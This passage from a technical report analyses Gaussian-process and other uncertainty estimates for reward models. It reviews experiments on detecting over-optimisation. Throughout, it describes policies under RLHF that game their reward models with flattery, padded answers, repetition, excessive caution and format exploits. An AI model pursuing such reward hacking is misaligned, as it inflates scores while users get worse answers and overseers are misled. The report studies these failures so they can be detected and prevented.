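4. For a new input, return the mean $\beta^{\top}\psi$ and the variance $\psi^{\top}A^{-1}\psi$.

Step 3 is the Laplace approximation again. For preference data, $\psi_i$ would be the difference between the random features of the preferred and the rejected response. The method needs one network and one pass per prediction, so it takes much less compute than an ensemble.

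SNGP usually turns the variance $s^2$ into a cautious prediction by dividing the output by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, which moves a classifier's probability towards 50%. For a reward, the same division would raise a negative score, so a pessimistic optimiser needs to subtract the error bar instead. Liu and colleagues find that $\sigma_f$ hardly affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs, probably because rescaling every error bar leaves their order unchanged. But a lower confidence bound depends on the scale, so good detection results do not show that the penalty is large enough.

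The 2022 experiments show how much each of the two ingredients contributes. The table uses the same measure as before, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows results for BERT, a small language model that sorts chatbot requests into 150 known types and should be uncertain about requests that fit none of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
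| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian-process output only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 |

On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian-process output produces all of the improvement. On text, spectral normalisation also helps, and SNGP slightly beats an ensemble of ten networks, which scored 0.964. The text result is closer to reward modelling, but it comes from detecting out-of-scope requests, which are about a different subject, whereas a flattering answer usually stays on the subject.

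*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) compared several single-network methods and found that stronger regularisation of the feature space was not reliably associated with better detection or calibration. These methods were also considerably worse calibrated than scalable Bayesian ones as inputs gradually shifted away from the training data.

### One length-scale for uneven distances

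Even without collapse, a network may stretch some regions of feature space and compress others. For example, going from polite to grovelling might move an answer about cooking by 1 unit and an answer about medicine by 10. With a kernel length-scale of 3, one exact rating of the polite cooking answer shrinks the error bar on the grovelling one to 0.32 of its prior value if the kernel is squared-exponential, or 0.70 if it is exponential. One exact rating of the polite medical answer leaves the error bar on the grovelling one above 0.99 of its prior value with either kernel.

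The length-scale is too long for cooking and too short for medicine. A pessimistic optimiser therefore incurs a smaller penalty for flattery in cooking answers than in medical ones, so it will tend to flatter in cooking answers, although raters may dislike it just as much there. Fitting the length-scale only finds a compromise, which depends mostly on the regions with the most data.

Uneven density also makes "far from the data" harder to define. Liu and colleagues define a distance-aware model as one whose uncertainty rises with the average distance to the training data. If the training data form two equal, tight clusters 10 units apart, that average is about 5 both inside either cluster and at the midpoint between them. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1 has low uncertainty inside the clusters and almost maximal uncertainty at the midpoint. This seems better than equal uncertainty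 in both places, which the definition requires.

One alternative is to measure support locally. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) combines three scores: how sparsely training examples surround an input in feature space, whether the spread of its neighbourhood has collapsed, and whether its features develop consistently from layer to layer. This adapts better to uneven spacing, but it lacks the formulas that connect a Gaussian process's error bar to a possible error in the reward.

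### Distances in 4,096 dimensions

Another problem is that with large feature vectors, almost all pairs of responses can be about equally far apart. LLaMA 7B's feature vectors have 4,096 coordinates. If these were independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the squared difference between two responses would average 2 per coordinate, or about 8,192 in total. The distance would then be about 90.5, with a standard deviation of only about 1.

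With $\ell=1$, the correlation between two typical responses is about $10^{-39}$ under the exponential kernel and $10^{-1779}$ under the squared-exponential. Every new response then has the full prior error bar. A pessimistic optimiser subtracts the same constant from all of them, so the penalty does not change their ranking.

A natural fix is to set $\ell$ to the typical distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues initialise $\ell$ to the average distance between feature vectors in a random subset of the data. With $\ell=90.5$, the typical correlation is 0.37 for the exponential kernel and 0.61 for the squared-exponential.

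These correlations still carry little information. When every pair has nearly the same correlation $\rho$, the reward behaves like a constant shared by all responses plus an independent part for each. A few hundred exact scores are enough to estimate the constant, which lowers the error bar on a new response to about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or 0.80 and 0.63. But the constant cancels when two responses are compared, so it cannot be estimated from comparisons and does not affect which response is better.

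With far more than 4,096 scores, the slight variation in distance starts to matter. When the squared-exponential kernel is expanded in powers of the inner product, 61% of its prior variance is in the constant, 30% is in a linear function of the features, and only 9% is in all the higher-order terms. The quadratic part alone has about 8 million coefficients, so with 100,000 exact scores the model learns little beyond the constant and linear parts, which leaves an error bar of about 0.3. The exponential kernel has 37% of its prior variance in the constant and 18% in the linear part, and its error bar stays near 0.7.

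Under either kernel, a drift in one trait barely changes the error bar. If a typical response's flattery coordinate rises to 5 standard deviations above average, its distance from the rest of the data grows from 90.5 to 90.6, well within the ordinary variation. The coordinate would have to reach about 13.5 standard deviations to add 1 to the distance. If raters scored the same response without the flattery, the flattering version is only $0.055\,\ell$ from it. Given that one exact score, the error bar is 0.32 under the exponential kernel and 0.06 under the squared-exponential, so the rougher exponential kernel again gives more warning.

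Real feature vectors are not this spread out. Their coordinates are correlated, so a few directions hold much of the variance. If the features are Gaussian and their covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

and the distances between random pairs vary by about $1/\sqrt{2D_{\text{eff}}}$ of their mean. For 4,096 equal directions this is 1.1%. If a developer samples pairs of responses and finds that the distances vary by 16%, the effective number is about 20. With 20 equal directions, a shift of 5 standard deviations in one of them increases the typical distance by 26%, which is noticeable.

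Image classifiers seem to be at the concentrated end. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues summarised a 640-dimensional feature space with ten inducing points, which are artificial data points that stand in for the full dataset. Using more did not improve accuracy or likelihood. Ten points are probably enough because the features form one cluster for each of the ten classes. A reward model's features may be less clustered, since the model learns a continuous score, but an isotropic kernel is of little use unless those features are far from independent.

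Reducing the number of feature dimensions makes distances more informative but increases the risk of collapse. GPDNN compresses the features to 25 dimensions, and van Amersfoort and colleagues give this as one reason for its poor uncertainty estimates.

Normalising the final feature vector also limits distances, because it puts all responses near the surface of a sphere, or of an ellipsoid after further scaling. With 4,096 coordinates of unit size, the radius is 64, so no two responses are more than 128 apart, or 1.4 length-scales when $\ell=90.5$. The correlation between any two responses therefore never falls below 0.24 for the exponential kernel or 0.37 for the squared-exponential, and the error bar never quite returns to its prior value. Karvonen and Oates's exception for data on a sphere protects only points off the sphere, and the policy's responses lie on it too.

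### The linear last layer

Many uncertainty methods for reward models avoid distances altogether and put a Bayesian linear model on the final features. Ober and colleagues describe this as a deep kernel with a linear base kernel. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the reward $\theta^{\top}\phi$ and the error bar

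$$b\sqrt{\phi^{\top}M^{-1}\phi},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top},$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of output weights, the sum covers every chosen and rejected response, and $b$ and $\lambda$ are constants.

As with the linear head described earlier, this kernel is not stationary, and pessimism rules out either a whole ray from the origin or none of it. If the network normalises its features, the policy can only move from one ray to another, and the error bar depends only on direction.

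A linear model assumes even more regularity than the squared-exponential kernel, because two exact scores on a line determine the reward along the whole line. Suppose that 10,000 ratings have noise of standard deviation 1, that the responses spread along one direction with standard deviation 1, and that the weight for that direction has a prior standard deviation of 1. The ratings reduce the uncertainty in the weight to 0.01. For a response ten standard deviations from the mean, the error bar falls from 10 before any data to 0.1. The error bar is 1% of its prior value at every distance, whereas under a stationary kernel with a fixed dataset it eventually returns to its prior value. If the reward starts to fall once raters notice flattery, the linear assumption is wrong, and the error bar does not account for that.

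Zhang and colleagues justify their error bar with a theorem for infinitely wide networks, which bounds the gap between true and predicted reward by the error bar plus a constant. They drop the constant because it does not affect comparisons between responses. Their matrix $M$ adds up individual feature vectors, although preferences give information only about differences between them. If all responses share a large component, $M$ implies low uncertainty about its weight, even though the comparisons provide no information about it.

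### Random features outside the data

SNGP's random features also turn the Gaussian process into a Bayesian linear model with 1,024 weights. In principle, 1,024 exact scores at different points are enough to determine every weight and reduce the error bar to zero everywhere, even if all the scores come from one small region. Even 512 exact scores would reduce the error bar to about 0.71 for a response unrelated to any of the data, whereas an exact Gaussian process would keep it at nearly its full prior value.

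Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect in one dimension, with training data in two groups separated by a gap. SNGP's error bars in the gap were wide with 1,000 data points, but with a million they were as narrow as within the groups. Liu and colleagues also show periodic ripples in the error bars, because a finite sum of cosines cannot decay smoothly to zero with distance.

Replacing the squared-exponential kernel with a rougher one does not solve this. Liu and colleagues mention that SNGP can be extended to Matérn kernels by drawing the entries of $w_j$ from a distribution with heavier tails. But the result is still a sum of 1,024 cosines, which is analytic, so the lower bound that keeps an exact Matérn error bar wide outside the data no longer applies. A developer who chose $\nu=1/2$ for safety would lose that protection once the dataset was large enough.

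Inducing points tend to have the opposite effect. The model can be no more certain than if it were given the exact reward at each inducing point, so having few of them limits how far the error bars can shrink. In the one-dimensional test, the inducing-point model's error bars in the gap were similar with 1,000 and with a million data points.

### Networks that imitate Matérn processes

An earlier line of work tried to build the Matérn prior into the network. It builds on Radford Neal's result that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide, with a kernel determined by the activation function and the distribution of the weights. In 2020, Meronen and colleagues worked backwards from the Matérn kernel to an activation function, which has the same shape as the response to a shock in the filtered-noise construction.

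The match is only local. Because the biases of the hidden units have a limited spread $\sigma_b$, the resulting kernel is a Matérn kernel multiplied by a Gaussian envelope, which reduces the prior standard deviation at $x$ by the factor

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2(2\sigma_b^2+\ell^2)}\right).$$

With $\sigma_b=2\ell$, the factor is 0.14 at six length-scales from the origin and 0.01 at nine. Far enough from the origin, the model predicts the prior mean with an error bar close to zero, so a pessimistic optimiser would treat a very strange response as safe and average.

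Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021) removed the envelope in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* by using activations that repeat, such as a sine wave. For a unit with activation $\sqrt2\sin(wx+b)$ and a uniformly random phase $b$, the average product of its values at $x$ and $x'$ is $\cos(w(x-x'))$, which depends only on $x-x'$. Averaging over $w$ gives a stationary kernel whose spectral density is the distribution of the weights. Gaussian weights give the squared-exponential kernel, and weights from a Student-t distribution with $2\nu$ degrees of freedom give the Matérn kernel. Triangle waves and a periodic version of the ReLU activation also work.

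The 2020 paper reports that its activations improved uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs, both in standard benchmarks and in a task that identifies radar transmitters. The periodic activations avoided overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and matched ordinary activations on familiar data. In 2020, Meronen and colleagues estimated uncertainty by dropping random units from the network and found that the dropout rate strongly affected the variance, so the kernel alone did not determine the size of the error bars. In a deep network, these activations are also stationary only in the inputs to their own layer. If earlier layers have already given two responses the same features, the Matérn layer cannot separate them.

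## Tests of uncertainty-aware reward models under optimisation

Experiments on uncertainty-aware reward models have included three kinds of test, which this report names by what they check. A *novelty test* checks whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar data than on data like the training set. An *error test* checks whether the reward model makes more mistakes where its uncertainty is high. An *early-warning test* checks whether, on the responses an optimiser selects, uncertainty rises before the true reward falls.

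Only the early-warning test directly addresses over-optimisation. An error bar can pass a novelty test by widening on computer code when the training data were all conversation, yet stay narrow on flattery. It can pass an error test by being wide when two answers are about equally good, since any model would often pick the wrong one. The early-warning test is also the hardest to run, because it requires optimising a policy progressively harder and measuring the true reward independently.

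### A preference model with a Gaussian-process layer

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (October 2025) reports the published experiment closest to the theory. It uses a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses as input and predicts how much better one response is than the other. This avoids the problem that comparisons don't determine the overall level of rewards. The model's last layer is the SNGP layer described earlier, whose random features approximate a squared-exponential kernel.

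The network is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training data are 6,766 human comparisons from a dataset called HelpSteer2-Preference. After two passes of training, a third pass with frozen weights computes the matrix that gives the variance $s^2$. The model then divides its predicted reward difference by

$$u=\sqrt{1+10\,s^2},$$

and $u$ serves as the uncertainty score. The factor of 10 is a setting of the experiment, and SNGP's usual factor is $\pi/8$, about 0.39. The Gaussian-process layer cost little accuracy: 87.3% on the benchmark RewardBench, against 87.7% for the same model with an ordinary output layer.

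The fixed random weights come from a standard Gaussian, as in SNGP, so the kernel's length-scale is 1. The paper mentions no rescaling of the hidden states. Without rescaling, if the hidden states had 4,096 independent coordinates of unit size, every new pair of responses would look unrelated to the training data.

The reported uncertainty scores suggest that this did not happen. The third pass covers 13,532 examples, counting each comparison in both orders. Under the published settings, a new pair unrelated to all of them would typically have an error bar $s$ of at least 1.1, or $u$ of at least 3.6. In both benchmarks, 98% of pairs had $u$ below 1.45, or an error bar below 0.33, so the benchmarks covered only the low end of the uncertainty scale. The low scores mean that either training brought the hidden states much closer together or the code rescaled them. An exact Gaussian process with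 this prior would give an unrelated pair an error bar of about 32, but the random-feature approximation can give one as small as 1.1 because there are more examples than its 4,096 features.

The model passes the novelty test because its uncertainty was consistently higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2. RM-Bench is designed to mislead reward models with attractive style. The model also passes the error test, since its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on both RewardBench and RM-Bench.

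The paper then uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as a slower but more accurate judge of the most uncertain pairs. As a control, it uses DeepSeek-R1 to judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
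| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. When 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs were sent to the judge, choosing them by uncertainty gained 13.9 points, compared with 9.1 for choosing them at random.

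Using uncertainty to decide when to call the judge beat calling it at random in all four subjects on RM-Bench, including chat (73.2% against 70.1%). The total number of calls was the same, so at least one subject improved without receiving more calls than under random choice. The uncertainty score therefore carried information within subjects, beyond separating out mathematics and code, where the judge is far better than the preference model.

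The gain was proportionally smallest on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. These pairs are the most like over-optimisation, and without the judge the preference model got only 44.9% of them right, worse than guessing. Choosing by uncertainty gained 1.4 times as much as random choice on hard pairs, compared with 1.7 times on easy pairs. The model must therefore have had low uncertainty when it made many of the errors caused by style.

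### The same model in reinforcement learning

In the second half of the experiment, the preference model trained a policy, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 19,456 prompts the policy wrote four responses, the preference model compared them in pairs, and the judge took over when $u$ exceeded a threshold. The results on two benchmarks that measure how often a policy's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model were:

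| Training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Preference model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Most uncertain pairs sent | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Random pairs sent | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Most uncertain pairs sent | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random pairs sent | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

The direction is consistent, but the differences are small. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals extend about two points either side, so the intervals around 29.8% and 28.1% overlap. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the average score was 7.63 out of 10 with 9.0% of pairs sent to the judge, below the 7.65 without it.

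Over-optimisation may never have begun in these runs. Training lasted a single pass of about 76 batches, and the policy trained without the judge ended up better than it started. The policy's responses also appeared similar to the preference model's training data, since only 9.0% of their pairs had $u$ above 1.30, compared with 42.5% on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench.

The early-warning question therefore remains open. The paper counts how many pairs crossed the threshold over the whole run, but it does not report how their uncertainty changed as the policy moved or measure true reward during the run. The reported results would look much the same if a policy had drifted towards an exploit while $u$ stayed at 1.1.

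### Predicting errors on a fixed test set

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) is the broadest error test. It compares four ways to get an error bar: an ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen features, an ensemble of eight lightly fine-tuned copies of the model, random dropout of units in a policy that also serves as a reward model, and the Bayesian linear head. The training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the base models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

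Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets.

The starting model had one of the largest effects. The two methods that use frozen features improved greatly when they started from a model already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs instead of a general language model, which most earlier work used. The gains from increasing model size shrank as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because confident mistakes did not decline as fast as confident correct predictions increased.

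All four methods had similar and fairly good calibration. But the measure for the error bars penalises an interval only if the observed frequency falls outside it, so an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* also scales the error bars differently for each method, by 2 for the ensemble of small networks and by 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. The widths therefore can't be compared across methods or used directly as the $\kappa s$ of a lower confidence bound.

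The feature space mattered more than the method used on top of it, which fits the theory. The results provide little evidence about kernels, because none of the four methods uses a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel, and a fixed test set contains few of the extreme responses where those kernels differ most. *RewardUQ* states that it left out reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the error bars separate from the complications of training.

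Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take a different approach, in work dated June 2026. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would receive, and a held-out set of ratings determines how wide the interval between quantiles must be to contain 90% of ratings. They rank the test responses by interval width and measure prediction quality on the half with the narrowest intervals. The measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the model explains:

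| Dataset | Random half | Ensemble's most certain half | Quantile model's most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

This is a clear success on the error test, though $R^2$ also depends on how varied the ratings in the chosen half are. The intervals mainly measure noise in the ratings for a given kind of response, not a lack of data, so a strange response that no rater has seen could still get a narrow interval. The 90% coverage guarantee also assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and optimisation breaks that assumption. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments don't include reinforcement learning, which they list as future work.

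A further weakness of their proposed training rule is that it can penalise good responses. The rule compares each response's score with its group's average, then multiplies the difference by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the interval widens. In their illustration, a padded response gets a spurious score of 20, a good response gets 8 and the group average is 9. The weight can remove the reward for padding, but the average remains 9, so the policy still learns to avoid the good response. The weight also cannot make the padded response's advantage negative, whereas subtracting a large enough penalty could. The same applies to dividing by $u$ in the preference model above.

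### Responses that an optimiser selected

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to increase optimisation pressure. Yu and colleagues (April 2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters and used an open reward model to select one. The questions have known answers, so the true reward is whether the selected answer is correct. Their uncertainty score is the error of a feature-predicting network, which they trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then applied the network to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard).

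In the table, the first figure in each cell is the best accuracy at any number of samples, and the second is the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Questions | Reward model only | Reward minus uncertainty | Lowest uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

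With 512 samples, the divergence is about 5.2 nats, so this reward model failed well before the 10 nats or so typical of OpenAI's experiments. The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K, a little over half on BigBench-Hard, and only about a quarter on MATH-500.

This is strong evidence that penalising unusual responses can help, because the true reward is objective and the optimisation pressure rises in a controlled way. It is less clear that the score measures uncertainty about the reward. On two of the three sets, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. Typical answers tend to follow the required format and reach a usual conclusion, so typicality may itself be a good predictor of correctness. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues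 suggest that the answer looked unfamiliar because it did not use the required format. An exploit that followed the format might not look unfamiliar.

The main results also omit what an early-warning test needs, which is how the uncertainty of the answers the reward model scores highest without the penalty changes as the number of samples grows. They show only that accuracy holds up after the penalty. A penalty can work without giving any warning if it removes a fixed group of badly formatted answers however many samples are drawn.

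One ablation by Yu and colleagues bears on smoothness, though it doesn't involve a kernel. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features more accurately, with an error of 0.127 instead of about 0.25, but worked less well as a penalty. Accuracy at 512 samples was 78.4% to 80.2% with the larger predictors and 81.3% to 82.2% with the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger predictor also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error stayed low on them. The squared-exponential kernel has the same weakness. However, the differences in accuracy are small, and the predictors differ in more than how far they generalise.

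### Distance from the starting policy

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, come closest to an early-warning test in reinforcement learning. Their reward model compresses each response into a vector $v$ and learns to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They measure how unusual a response is by its Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses,

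$$D(v)=\sqrt{(v-m)^{\top}C^{-1}(v-m)},$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's vectors. A step in a direction in which ordinary responses hardly vary counts for more than an equal step in a direction in which they vary a lot. The training objective is the predicted reward minus a multiple of this distance.

Unlike the error bar of a Bayesian linear head, this distance does not shrink as preference data accumulate, because $C$ is an average over responses rather than a sum. It also has no upper limit, whereas the uncertainty from a stationary kernel does. But it measures departure from the starting policy rather than a lack of human judgements, so the penalty on unusual responses would stay the same even if raters had scored thousands of them.

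Miao and colleagues counted a response as an outlier if its vector lay so far from the starting policy's distribution that less than 1% of that policy's responses would lie farther away, assuming their vectors were Gaussian. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. The policy's win rate against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4, fell in the later stages of training. The pattern appeared across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Responses that GPT-4 marked as showing known forms of reward hacking, such as excessive caution or repetition, consistently lay far from the starting distribution.

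One proposed use of this signal is early stopping, which works well only if the share of outliers rises some time before the win rate falls. In the main results, the two changes are reported as happening together, with no measure of how far one precedes the other. GPT-4 is also used both to identify hacking and to judge quality, with no separate measure of the true reward, so a bias in GPT-4 would affect both judgements.

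In their comparisons, outliers in an ordinary reward model's feature space did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Even in the compressed space, Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones in the case they tested, while Mahalanobis distance succeeded. An isotropic Gaussian-process kernel uses Euclidean distance, so changing $\nu$ would not have helped in that case. Rescaling the vectors with $C$ before applying the kernel would make it use Mahalanobis distance.

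A compressed space works better even though compression discards information, which is the cause of feature collapse. This may be because the compression also pulls all the vectors towards a single standard Gaussian distribution, which may make distances more comparable across the space.

The penalty helped most where reward hacking remained. With Llama2-7B and prompts that test harmlessness, the policy trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against one trained by the same method without it, and lost 16.3%. On prompts that test helpfulness, where Miao and colleagues saw no remaining explicit hacking, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

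### Agreement and disagreement between reward models

Ensembles are the older approach to uncertainty in reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model as the true reward and found that pessimistic ensembles almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. In 2024, researchers looked for substitutes that needed less compute. Zhang and colleagues used the last-layer error bar discussed earlier. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* used Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to small trainable matrices added to a frozen network, and reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling.

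*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members can share the same error. Disagreement was more useful between models that differed in pretraining than between models that differed only in fine-tuning, but some exploits still scored well with every member. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, all the members may give high scores to answers that are too long. An over-smooth kernel fails in a similar way, because it also gives almost no probability to the reward falling beyond the data.

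Disagreement can also rise for reasons other than distance from the data. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference pairs at three levels of conservatism, set by a coefficient $\beta$, with higher values keeping the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version on GSM8K questions to increase the average score from three small reward models, and used the share of correct answers as the true reward.

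| Conservatism $\beta$ | Hacking damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The headline finding is weak because three values would fall into perfect order by chance one time in six, and there are no repeated runs or error bars. The measure of damage is also fragile. It divides the reward model's score and the true reward by their sizes at the start of the run, subtracts the true reward from the score, and adds up the difference only when it is positive. In the least conservative run, the difference falls to about −3 million, which would happen if the measured accuracy at the start was zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant. Any later correct answer would then make the difference very negative, and the run would appear almost free of hacking whatever the reward model's score did.

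The mechanism Sahoo and colleagues propose is that conservative training narrows the range of the policy's responses, but entropy, which measures that range, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels. Their derivation also gives the opposite sign from the proposition it is meant to prove.

In their measurements, the responses moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data as conservatism increased, with cosine distance falling from about 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement between the reward models rose. Ranking the three policies by a distance-based error bar would therefore have given the opposite order from ranking them by ensemble disagreement. With only three policies, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that we cannot assume the two measures of uncertainty will agree.

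Sorted by the kind of test, the recent results look like this:

| Source of uncertainty | Novelty test | Error test | Early-warning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process layer on a preference model | Passed on two benchmarks | Passed on two benchmarks | Not run |
| Four methods in one comparison | Not run | Depends strongly on the starting model | Not run |
| Quantile intervals | Not run | Passed on data like the training data | Not run |
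| Error in predicting features, with best-of-n | Suggested by examples | Typical answers were more often correct | Penalty helped; timing not reported |
| Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy | Not run separately | Matched GPT-4's labels of hacking | Rose during hacking; lead not reported |
| Disagreement among three reward models | Higher on slightly more familiar responses | Not run on individual responses | No reliable result |

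### A direct comparison of kernels

No published experiment appears to have varied $\nu$, or compared Matérn and squared-exponential kernels, on reward or preference data under optimisation. The predictions about kernels therefore rest on mathematics and on experiments in other fields, although existing methods would be enough to test them decisively.

The simplest version uses one reward model and one policy. A gold reward model labels 10,000 pairs of responses. The experimenters train a smaller reward model on the labels, freeze its feature vectors, and fit four Gaussian processes to those vectors and labels, three with Matérn kernels ($\nu=1/2$, $3/2$ and $5/2$) and one with the squared-exponential kernel. The kernel matrix for the 20,000 responses takes 3.2 gigabytes, so an exact calculation is practical. Random features would spoil the comparison because they remove the Matérn kernels'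 protection outside the data.

They then optimise the policy against the reward model's score alone, without using the error bars, so all four kernels are evaluated on the same responses. Best-of-n sampling with $n$ up to 60,000 reaches about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning can go further. At each level of optimisation pressure, they record the gold reward and each kernel's error bar on the policy's advantage over the reference policy.

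For each kernel, we plot the gold reward against the error bar as optimisation proceeds. A useful summary is the lead, the number of nats by which the error bar reaches half of its prior value before the gold reward peaks. A negative lead would mean that the error bar reached that value after the peak, too late to serve as a warning. The theory predicts that the lead will be longest for the exponential kernel and shortest for the squared-exponential.

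Several settings need to vary:

- **Length-scale and prior variance.** Each kernel should run once with fixed values, such as a length-scale equal to the typical distance between responses, and once with values fitted to the data, since fitting can undo the caution of a rough kernel.
- **Amount of data.** Repeating the test with 5,000 and 20,000 comparisons from the same range of responses would check the most distinctive prediction, that extra data shorten the squared-exponential kernel's lead much more than the exponential kernel's.
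- **Noise.** Noise-free labels like those of Gao and colleagues favour the collapse of the squared-exponential error bar, so the test should also use labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Distance.** Given the results of Miao and colleagues, each kernel should run on the raw feature vectors and on vectors rescaled by their covariance.

In a second stage, a separate policy would maximise the lower confidence bound under each kernel. Using the same $\kappa$ for every kernel would be misleading, because a rough kernel has wider error bars and could look best just by keeping the policy near its starting point. The experimenters should try a range of $\kappa$ for each kernel, then compare the highest gold reward each kernel reaches and how much of it remains as optimisation continues.

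If the four error bars rose at the same point, smoothness would matter less in practice than in theory, probably because distances in the feature space carried too little information. If none of them rose before the gold reward fell, the features would probably be the cause, and a rougher kernel would not fix the problem. The same plots should include the KL divergence as a baseline, because it also rises as the policy moves and requires no Gaussian process.
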